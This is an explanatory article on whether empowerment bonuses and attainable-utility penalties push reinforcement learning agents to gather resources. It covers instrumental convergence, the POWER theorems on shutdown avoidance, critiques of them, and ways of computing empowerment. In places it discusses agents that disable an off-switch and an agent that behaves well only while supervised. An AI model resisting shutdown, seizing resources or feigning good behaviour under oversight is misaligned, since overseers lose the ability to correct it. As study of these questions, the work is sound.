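# Empowerment rewards and attainable-utility penalties: do they make agents gather resources?

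## Agents, rewards and what counts as gathering resources

Empowerment and attainable utility are numerical measures of how much an artificial agent could do from its current situation. Both are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act to maximize a numerical reward. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions control what it will later observe, and researchers usually add it to the reward. Attainable utility measures how well the agent could do at a given task if it pursued that task. A method called attainable utility preservation (AUP) tracks attainable utility for several tasks and reduces the reward when an action changes any of these values.

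Money, tools and access help with almost any goal, so a capable agent might try to acquire them whatever its task. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and it is an old worry about capable machines. Empowerment rewards and attainable-utility penalties bear on it because a measure of how much an agent could do might help a designer curb that tendency, but might also strengthen it.

### Values in a corridor

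The standard model of an agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discount factor makes a reward worth less the longer it takes to arrive. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17.

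The optimal value V(s) of a state is the most discounted reward that any policy can expect to collect from there. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same thing with the next action fixed: the agent takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. Each defines the other:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), and V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

Here R is the reward function, P gives the transition probabilities, and the sum runs over possible next states s′.

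The attainable utility of a reward function in a given state is its optimal value from that state. In Murphy's illustration, a corridor of three cells has an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down, the run ends at either exit, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only for entering the lower exit. With γ = 0.9, the attainable utility is 1 in the bottom cell, 0.9 in the middle cell, because the reward comes one step later, and 0.81 in the top cell. A different reward function, such as one that gives 1 at the upper exit instead, has its own attainable utility in each cell.

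| Where the agent is | Q-value of moving down (lower exit pays) | Q-value of moving up (lower exit pays) | Attainable utility, lower exit | Attainable utility, upper exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cell | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Middle cell | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bottom cell | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Past either exit | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Moving between cells slightly raises one attainable utility and slightly lowers the other. Leaving the corridor reduces both to zero, because the agent can pursue nothing once its run is over. The size of these changes depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0 only immediate reward counts, so both attainable utilities are zero in the middle cell, as they are after the run ends. With γ very close to 1, both utilities are nearly the same in all three cells.

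### Bits and coins

Attainable utility needs a reward function to start from. Empowerment does without one and counts in bits, the unit of information theory. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so that rarer outcomes carry more, and the average over all outcomes is the entropy:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. A coin with heads on both sides has zero entropy (*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations*, 2025). For N possible outcomes, the maximum entropy is log₂ N bits, reached when all are equally likely.

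Mutual information measures how much one uncertain thing reveals about another. Suppose a friend in the next room flips a fair coin and calls out the result. If the friend is always right, the call removes all of the uncertainty and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the friend calls heads or tails at random, it is 0. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. In symbols,

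I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

the uncertainty about X minus what remains of it once Y is known. As Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, point out, the quantity is symmetric, it never falls below zero, and it cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies.

If the friend instead places the coin by hand, the placing is an action and the call is an observation. If the friend always chooses heads, the mutual information falls to zero because there is nothing to find out, even though the line between the rooms works as well as before. Channel capacity avoids this problem by taking the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, so it measures how much someone could send down the line, regardless of what they do send.

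### Acquiring, keeping and staying on

Resource gathering means moving to states from which the agent can reach more outcomes, or can reach the same ones sooner or more reliably. In the corridor, a key to a side door would add an outcome. Skates that let the agent cover two cells in a move would make both exits quicker to reach, and would raise both attainable utilities in the middle cell from 0.9 to 1. If the floor were slippery, boots with a good grip would make each move more reliable. Money is the usual example of a resource because it could buy all of these.

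The definition has to refer to many outcomes rather than all of them, because picking up the skates lowers the value attainable under a reward function that rewards empty hands. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats money, energy and compute as all-purpose resources because they make an agent more effective at any end, but concedes that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". A resource can also be useful to have but not worth fetching. An agent in the middle cell that is heading for the lower exit uses one move to put on the skates and saves one move by wearing them. Its Q-value is 0.9 either way, so it has no reason to put them on, even though they raise both attainable utilities.

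People often conflate gathering resources with keeping the options one already has and with staying switched on. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) separates resource acquisition from self-preservation and gives a different reason for each. More resources make the agent better at achieving its end, while self-preservation ensures that a future version of it is still there to pursue the same end. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) also separates the two. The literature on power-seeking tends to blend these ideas. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes "optionality" as reaching and holding states from which more future goals remain achievable, which covers both acquiring and keeping, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) sums up an earlier result as "keeping options open and staying alive".

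Evidence about whether an agent stays on is not necessarily evidence about whether it gathers resources. An agent that stands in the middle cell forever stays on and keeps both exits within reach, but gathers nothing. An agent that fetches the skates while a supervisor watches, ready to switch it off, gains ability at the risk of its survival. There is also theoretical disagreement about survival. *The Veto Variable* quotes a critic of instrumental convergence who would give no better than even odds that an agent makes choices that promote its own survival.

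Much of the formal work uses shutdown avoidance as a stand-in for gathering resources, partly because it is easier to model. Shutdown can be a single terminal state that every action leads back to, whereas resources require a model of what they let the agent do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It proves that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. It conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources.

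The last row of the table gives a better reason for the substitution. Shutdown reduces almost every attainable utility to zero. If a supervisor is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch leaves all of those utilities higher than waiting would, which is arithmetically the same as picking up a very good tool. A penalty that catches one should therefore catch the other. However, disabling the switch preserves nearly all of every attainable utility, while the skates changed only two of them by a tenth, so a penalty large enough to protect the switch could still be too small to stop the agent from picking up the skates. The baseline also matters, because an agent that disables its switch has gained options compared with doing nothing but has only kept the ones it had in its starting state.

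### Two proposals and one question

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv sought a utility function that designers would not have to rewrite for every new system and task. They drew on examples of animals that strive for dominance, people and states that strive for money and control, and board games such as Othello, where it is good to have many moves available. They proposed rewarding the agent for its empowerment, the capacity of the channel from its next few actions to what its sensors register afterwards. An agent has zero empowerment if it has a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation, and one bit if it can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. A dead agent also has zero empowerment, because its actions all have the same effect. Although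 the pursuit of money was part of the motivation, the paper's motto, "keep your options open", sounds more like advice to keep what one has than to gather more.

The other proposal was a response to badly written reward functions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) imagined a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and that knocks over a vase of water because the vase is in the way. Designers cannot list everything such a robot should leave undamaged. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggested penalizing the agent whenever an action changes its attainable utilities, compared with the no-op, the action of doing nothing. These utilities are calculated for auxiliary reward functions, which the designer can draw at random. Breaking a vase interferes with every objective that involves vases, possibly including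 the one the designers should have written down, so an agent that preserves its attainable utilities probably remains able to pursue the right objective once somebody supplies it. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explained that an agent that evades correction only gains ability compared with being shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. They tested the method in five small grid worlds, one of which contains an off-switch and none of which contains a tool or a store of anything to collect.

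A measure that is sensitive to resources gives an agent an incentive to gather or avoid them only when it enters the reward, and the effect then depends on its sign, baseline and weight. Amodei and colleagues observed that an agent locked in a small room has low empowerment and that one with a key has more. Adding empowerment to the reward gives the agent a reason to pick up the key. Subtracting it, which they suggested as a way to limit side effects, gives the agent a reason to leave the key alone, although the key adds the same number of bits of empowerment in both cases. Empowerment rewards may make agents acquisitive and attainable-utility penalties may make them modest, but neither result follows from what the two quantities measure.

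The skates raise the average of the two attainable utilities by 0.1. If the designer multiplies this change by a weight w and adds it to the reward, the agent gets a bonus of 0.1w for acquiring the skates. An absolute penalty with the same weight applies to any change, so it reduces the reward by 0.1w. A decrease-only penalty leaves the reward unchanged when the agent acquires the skates and reduces it only if the agent later throws them away.

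The baseline is the state from which the designer measures change. Suppose a conveyor belt was going to deliver the skates anyway. Accepting them changes nothing relative to what would happen if the agent did nothing, but it is a change of 0.1 from the starting state. An absolute penalty measured from the starting state therefore gives the agent a reason to send them back.

Whether an absolute penalty deters the agent depends on the weight, w. Suppose the corridor is longer, and the skates would speed up the agent's task by enough to add 0.05 in discounted reward. Counting only the penalty for taking the skates, 0.1w, the agent leaves them if w is above one half, because the penalty then exceeds the gain. If w is below one half, it takes them.

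Whether empowerment rewards and AUP penalties make agents gather resources therefore depends on whether, and how much, the measured quantity changes when the agent gains money, a tool or access. It also depends on whether the reward built from that quantity makes the gain worth pursuing. An empowerment bonus and an AUP penalty differ in both the quantity and its sign in the reward, so a difference in the agents' behaviour does not show whether the quantity or the sign caused it. Separating their effects requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

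## Why ordinary reward maximisers tend to gather resources

An agent may gather resources without any empowerment bonus because they help it earn its ordinary reward. A bonus or a penalty adds to this tendency or works against it, so understanding the effect of either requires first knowing how strong the tendency is and what causes it.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro conjectured that goal-directed superintelligent machines might have an incentive to gain power to better achieve their goals, as *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* recounts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual form in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the things that are useful for many different goals in many different circumstances. An agent that makes paperclips and an agent that makes people look happy would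 both do better with more computing power, though neither values it for its own sake.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement combines two claims, that some things help with most goals and that most agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that maximises a single reward function, however, has no reason to protect anything the function leaves out.

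### POWER and its two corrections

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues turned the first claim into a number. They call it POWER, in capitals to set it apart from the everyday word. It is attainable utility, the quantity that AUP tracks one reward function at a time, averaged over many reward functions and then corrected in two ways:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

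E is the average over reward functions R from a chosen distribution, and V(s) is the optimal value of state s under each R. Rewards here are assigned to states, so V(s) includes the reward for being in s now.

Subtracting R(s) removes the first reward, which the agent cannot affect. The remaining rewards arrive at least one step later, so they all carry a factor of γ, which dividing by γ cancels. Multiplying by 1 − γ then turns the total into a weighted average per step. Without this factor, an agent that earns 1 at every step would collect 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99, and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For an agent that stays forever in a state with reward r, the value at γ = 0.9 is 10r. Subtracting the first reward leaves 9r, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives r. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

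In the paper's running example, the agent starts in a state with three exits and cannot return after leaving. One exit leads to shutdown, where the agent stays forever. Another leads to a room on the right with two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The third leads to a similar room on the left, except that from the upper state the agent can only step back to the lower one. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

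Shutdown leads to a single future, so its POWER is the average of one random reward, which is 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in whichever state has the higher reward. The chance that both rewards are below x is x², so the larger reward has density 2x and average ∫ 2x² dx from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

The same steps work for any number of options. Suppose the agent can choose between k absorbing outcomes, which are states it never leaves. The chance that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, so the largest has density kxᵏ⁻¹ and average ∫ kxᵏ dx = k/(k + 1). With three outcomes, such as eating candy, eating chocolate or hugging a friend, POWER is 3/4. This holds at every discount factor γ if the outcomes are one step away, and in the limit as γ approaches 1 if they are further off.

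The left-hand room is in between. If its upper state has the higher reward, the agent alternates between states and collects that reward only every other step. Averaging over both cases gives (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| Where the agent is | What it can do from there | POWER at γ = 0.1 | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left room, lower state | Stay, or alternate between two states | 0.65 | 0.59 |
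| Right room, lower state | Stay in either state | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each new option adds less POWER than the one before. Under uniform rewards, going from k outcomes to k + 1 raises POWER by 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which is 1/6 for the second outcome and 1/110 for the tenth. A key that opens one more door therefore matters much more to an agent with one exit than to an agent with nine.

### From POWER to behaviour

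An ordinary reward maximiser gets no reward for having POWER. Whether such agents tend to gather resources depends on how many reward functions make gathering optimal, which has to be calculated separately from POWER.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal companion to the paper, has a small game that shows the connection. The agent can eat candy, which ends its choices, or wait one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Let c and w be the rewards for candy and for waiting, and m the better of the other two. Candy earns c per step on average, while waiting earns (1 − γ)w + γm. Because c is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below a given number in that range is the number itself. The chance that waiting is optimal is therefore the average of (1 − γ)w + γm, or

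(1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

A very short-sighted agent is as likely to take the candy as to wait. At γ = 0.9, waiting is optimal for 65% of reward functions, and the share rises to two thirds as γ approaches 1. If the agent instead spends the step picking up a key that opens nine rooms, rather than waiting for two treats, picking up the key is optimal for 86% of reward functions at γ = 0.9. None of these reward functions depends on the key itself. The agent fetches it because the best of nine rooms is usually worth more than the one outcome available without the key.

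For a far-sighted agent, counting the outcomes each move leaves within reach is often enough to tell how likely that move is to be optimal. In one position from a game with the rules of tic-tac-toe, five moves end the game and a sixth leaves five final positions within reach. All ten final positions are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the sixth move is optimal half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time.

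### The symmetry argument

The published theorems rely on the structure of the environment. They do not require rewards to be independent and uniformly distributed, which nobody expects of real reward functions.

Each state in the left-hand room has a counterpart on the right: entrance with entrance, lower with lower, and upper with upper. Every route through the left-hand room therefore has a matching route on the right that visits the corresponding states at the same times. The right-hand room also lets the agent stay in the upper state, which the left-hand room does not. Turner and colleagues describe the right branch as containing a copy of the left.

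If going left is strictly better under some reward function, swapping the rewards of paired states makes going right strictly better. Suppose the best route on the left earned a total of L before the swap. Its counterpart on the right now earns L, while every route on the left earns what its counterpart on the right used to earn, which was less than L. Swapping again restores the original rewards, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each reward function that favours left is therefore matched with a different one that favours right, and those favouring left can never be in the majority.

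"Most" has a technical meaning in these results. Take one reward function and list every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. "Most reward functions favour right over left" means that on every such list, at least as many entries strictly favour right as strictly favour left. This allows ties. If one of the example's eight states gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, three of the eight shuffles favour going left, three favour going right, one favours shutdown, and one puts the reward on the starting state, where it makes no difference. When two states give a reward, more shuffles favour right than left, because an agent can stay in either of the right-hand states but has to keep leaving the upper left one. The count gives every shuffle equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others in practice.

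The argument assumes that the agent cannot enter one branch and then cross to the other. Many resources don't meet this condition, because an agent can, for example, pick up a tool and put it down again. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. For an agent with γ = 0.99, holding a tool that it could pick up or put down in one step therefore adds at most 0.01 to its POWER. Holding a tool that someone else is about to take could add far more. In these models, a far-sighted agent gains most from gathering resources it would otherwise lose access to.

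What counts as a resource also depends on what the agent already has. In the companion post's example, a traveller who has to reach a random point on Earth would probably start by driving to the nearest airport, but not if she owned a jet that could take her anywhere from where she was.

### When more POWER is a detour

It is not true by definition that optimal policies tend to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent can go to one of two states. With uniformly distributed rewards and a discount factor approaching 1, the first state has POWER 3/4 and the second 2/3, but going to the first is optimal with probability only 1/3.

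A simple layout produces these numbers. One path leads to a junction with two final outcomes beyond it. The other leads to a camp, where the agent can stay forever or walk on to the junction. The camp gives access to three lasting outcomes and the junction to two, hence 3/4 and 2/3. But each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and the agent has a reason to visit the camp only if staying there is best. If either of the other two is best, the agent reaches it sooner by going straight to the junction.

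The two measures differ because POWER averages how well the agent could do, while the probability that an action is optimal only counts the reward functions that favour it. An agent that knows its goal has no use for options that only serve other goals. The skates in the corridor were a similar case. The prediction that ordinary maximisers gather resources is most reliable when the resource lies on the way to most outcomes and the alternative rules those outcomes out.

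### Which reward functions count

Designers do not pick reward functions by shuffling values among states. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that results which assume almost nothing about the designers show at most that designers should use some judgment. His later paper applies this to a single agent in the three-exit environment. An agent that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to the two inner states of the left-hand room and 1 to those of the right-hand room will shut itself down. Most shuffles of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it actually has. Thorstad compares this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means that most shuffles of his values favour a crime, but it does not make it any more likely that he would have grown up a criminal.

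Turner and colleagues accept part of this. Their claim about an arbitrary reward function applies when there is no other information, and they note that designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that it may still be hard to find a shuffle that does not reward harmful power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further and argues that training would reinforce the wrong kind of goal. An agent that foresees penalties for bad behaviour would behave well while people supervise it, and the high reward it earned would strengthen whatever goal motivated that behaviour. This argument concerns what could happen once an agent has such a goal, and gives less reason to expect the agent to develop one in the first place.

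The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He assumes only that the process generating an agent's utilities is impartial between outcomes, rules out no pattern of utilities in advance, and almost never produces an agent that values all outcomes equally. On his simplest definition, an agent gains power if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, plus some new ones. He proves that a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. If the new set of achievable distributions extends the old one in every direction, as it might when the agent gains an all-purpose resource, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1 and would accept a small enough risk to reach it.

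However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two positions, each with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the others gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 0.92 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 0.11 and 0.25, so it prefers the second. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, the two positions cannot be ranked by power in a way that predicts behaviour.

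The companion post gives a simpler example of the same problem, in which one branch of a fork leads to no further choice and the other leads to one more choice. If rewards cluster towards the high end of their range, then at one discount factor about 91% of reward functions favour the branch with no further choice.

### Goals that survive training

In a 2023 note, Turner called the companion post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. A reward function shapes an agent during training, and the trained agent need not be maximising it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption that policies are optimal. Turner and Tadepalli consider decision procedures that range from optimal to random, including some that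 learn, and find that many are retargetable, meaning that changing their inputs can redirect their choices. They prove that retargetability is sufficient for a tendency to seek power.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin always sits at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" belong to this set. When researchers moved the coin, a trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

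Suppose the agent is in a new situation, from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training, and can choose whether to shut down. Training does not constrain the rewards of these new states, so swapping them keeps a goal in the compatible set. In this model, the shutdown state gives its reward only once, while the agent can revisit each of n other states often enough to collect more than one discounted reward. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown reward with that of any of the n states gives a goal that favours staying on, and each swap gives a different goal. So for every compatible goal that accepts shutdown, at least n avoid it, which is a share of at least n/(n + 1). With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

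The arithmetic resembles the count of absorbing outcomes, and something similar should hold for a tool that opens n unfamiliar outcomes. But Krakovna and Kramar prove the result only for shutdown, and under strong assumptions: the agent learns a goal at all, training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and nothing familiar is within reach. Thorstad would reject the assumption of random selection. He argues that wider training narrows the ways goals go wrong, and reports that the language model GPT-4o, when he told it to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent, but this answer does suggest that training favoured some goals over others, which a uniform draw ignores.

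### From options to power over people

Thorstad's other main objection is that the theorems show that most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the worry about AI is that agents will take resources from people. As he notes, Turner and colleagues offer the link between the two only as a conjecture. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that an agent would try to put itself in a better position to achieve its goals, but he denies that we can infer from this how much it would take, or from whom. An agent that wants to save the whales, for example, also seeks POWER. His objection leaves intact the modest claim that ordinary maximisers tend to gather resources, but it leaves us without an estimate of how much they would gather.

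His Dreamland example is a stronger objection to the counting itself. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything else, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. One could accept this, which would give designers an easy way to contain agents. Or one could answer that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so the network would attract it no more than a single state does. The second answer seems to me to work arithmetically only if rewards attach to features that states share, and then one can no longer shuffle rewards freely among states.

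The number of options an agent has therefore depends on which differences matter to its goal. For example, a thousand distinguishable kinds of scrap metal count as a thousand options only for an agent that cares which kind it gets.

Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis best predicts behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already good or the attempt had serious downsides. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

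An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings but would give way if any one of them asked for something else, so each can get any pizza. When people want different things and will not give way, one person's control limits another's.

The AI researcher Harris explored this conflict in 2022 in simulations with one agent representing a human and another representing an AI. In the simplest version, both agents move on a three-by-three grid, and their rewards depend on both agents' positions. The human agent first learns its policy alone. That policy then stays fixed while the AI agent learns the best response to it. The simulation averages over many pairs of reward functions to find each agent's POWER.

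When the human and AI agents always had identical rewards, the human agent had the most POWER when both were in the central cell, where each has the most moves available. When their rewards were independent, it had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI agent was in a corner. Giving the AI agent more options now reduced the human agent's POWER, although neither had a goal opposed to the other's. On a larger and more complicated grid, forbidding the agents to occupy the same cell made the effect stronger. These agents compete over positions and have no money or tools to collect. The human agent also never learns to respond to the AI agent, which may account for part of the POWER it loses.

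## How empowerment is defined and computed

Empowerment depends on what the agent can do, what its sensors register afterwards, and how its actions affect those readings. Unlike POWER, it doesn't require anyone to choose a distribution of reward functions.

Suppose the agent is in state s. Let A stand for its next n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and let O be what it observes after the last of them. The n-step empowerment of s is

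Eₙ(s) = max I(A; O | s),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. The number n is the horizon. Papers that use natural logarithms report empowerment in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a second paper from 2005, picture an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence it likes. Its empowerment is the most information it could inject into its own sensor by choosing what to do.

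### Counting outcomes

The mutual information in the definition equals H(O | s) − H(O | A, s), the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. In a deterministic world, the state and actions determine the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that empowerment is then log₂ N, where N is the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart.

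For example, an agent in a large room divided into square cells can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. A move into a wall leaves it where it is, and its only sensor registers which cell it is in. One step from open floor can end in any of five cells, but one step from a corner can end in only three, because walls block two of the moves.

| Horizon | Action sequences | Cells within reach, open floor | Empowerment, open floor | Cells within reach, corner | Empowerment, corner |
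|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 steps | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 5 steps | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 21 | 4.39 bits |

Salge and colleagues report five-step empowerment values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits for a ten-by-ten maze with the same five actions, so the agent can reach 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best.

Because of the logarithm, a new outcome adds more empowerment when the agent has few outcomes available. A tool that lets the agent reach ten more cells within five steps adds 0.56 bits in the corner and 0.22 bits on open floor. POWER showed similar diminishing returns, but it can't exceed 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. Empowerment has no such ceiling, since every doubling of the number of outcomes adds another bit.

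### Why the definition takes a maximum

Empowerment describes the state an agent is in, not how the agent usually behaves. An agent that always stays put sends no information through its actions, but its empowerment on open floor is still 5.93 bits at a horizon of five, because it could have gone to any of 61 cells.

Choosing actions uniformly at random gives 3.54 bits on open floor, below the maximum of 3.70, because it favours the starting cell. Of the 25 two-step sequences, five end where they began, while only one reaches each of the four cells two steps away in a straight line. The best distribution makes all reachable cells equally likely, so each of the five sequences that return to the start gets a probability of 1/65, and each sequence that is the only way to reach its cell gets 1/13.

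The difference can be much larger. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Random choice gives about 0.08 bits, as if the agent had almost no influence, but the maximum is 1 bit because the agent can choose between two outcomes. In another of their examples, the agent has two actions, and all but one of the 32 five-step sequences leave it in a trap. Random choice gives the equivalent of 1.14 outcomes because the agent nearly always ends up in the trap, while the maximum is 2 at any horizon. One of these two outcomes is the trap, so the definition counts the ability to reach a dead end like any other ability, although the agent's empowerment falls to zero once it is there.

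### Actions that sometimes fail

Noise reduces empowerment even when it leaves the number of outcomes unchanged. Suppose an agent has two levers, one for a red lamp and one for a green lamp, and the wrong lamp lights one time in ten. If the agent pulls each lever half the time, the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the same as for the friend who gets the coin wrong one time in ten.

No other way of pulling the levers sends more information. An agent that pulls the red lever 90% of the time, for example, sends only 0.21 bits. The empowerment is therefore 0.531 bits, equivalent to 1.44 perfectly reliable outcomes. A repair that made the levers perfectly reliable would raise it to 1 bit without adding a new outcome, so empowerment can increase with reliability as well as with the number of reachable outcomes.

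### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

With the levers, pulling each half the time is best by symmetry. In general, finding the best distribution requires a search, and the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which two engineers published independently in 1972. For example, an agent at a stiff door can wait, which leaves the door shut, or push, which opens it half the time.

The algorithm starts by giving every action the same probability. It then works out how likely each outcome is overall, which here means 3/4 for shut and 1/4 for open. Next it scores each action a by how far its outcomes depart from that overall pattern:

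d(a) = Σ p(o | a) log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)].

Waiting scores log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. Pushing scores 0.208 bits, because half the time it has the same result as waiting. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats. The average score in each round is the current estimate of empowerment.

| Round | Probability of pushing | Score of waiting | Score of pushing | Estimated empowerment |
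|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| After one round | 0.46 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

At the limit, both actions have the same score, so shifting probability from one to the other gains nothing. Salge and colleagues point out that every action must start with a probability above zero, because multiplication would leave a probability of zero unchanged.

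For a horizon of n steps, the algorithm treats each sequence of n actions as one large action. Five basic actions give 5ⁿ sequences, which is 3,125 for five steps and almost 10 million for ten. In the version by Jung and colleagues, each round compares every sequence with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. Going from five steps to ten therefore multiplies the work by nearly 10 million. In a deterministic world, one can avoid this by marking which states are reachable after each step, without listing the routes. This shortcut doesn't work when there is noise, because the probability of reaching each state then depends on the route.

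Salge and colleagues describe a method that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extends those, and prunes again. This makes longer horizons feasible to compute but can discard a sequence whose value would only appear later. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) still treats the exponential growth as a practical limit on n.

### Estimating empowerment with neural networks

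Even a short horizon is too much when the observations are images. A black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to list. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided listing them by reading the channel backwards. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals

I(A; O | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | O, s),

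the variety of the agent's actions minus the uncertainty about them that remains after seeing where they led. They trained a neural network q, the decoder, to guess from the start and end states which actions the agent had taken. On average no guesser can do better than one that knows the true probabilities. Hence

I(A; O | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | O, s)].

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound. In the lever example, a decoder that assigns the red lever a 90% probability when the red lamp lights is exactly right, and the bound equals 0.531 bits. With the same levers, the estimate falls to 0.32 bits if the decoder is overconfident and assigns 99%, and to zero if it assigns 50%.

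Training alternates between fitting the decoder to recorded runs and shifting the distribution over action sequences towards those the decoder can identify. Another network output learns to give a state's score directly, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the search each time. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

Mohamed and Rezende compared the estimates with exact values in small rooms of at most 400 states, at a horizon of five. In a two-room layout, the correlation between estimated and exact scores was 1.00 and R² was 0.90, which suggests that the estimates ranked the cells correctly but were somewhat off in level or scale. The ranking is enough if the agent only looks for the highest score, but a designer who adds empowerment to a task reward also needs the scale, because it determines how much task reward the agent would give up for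 another bit of empowerment.

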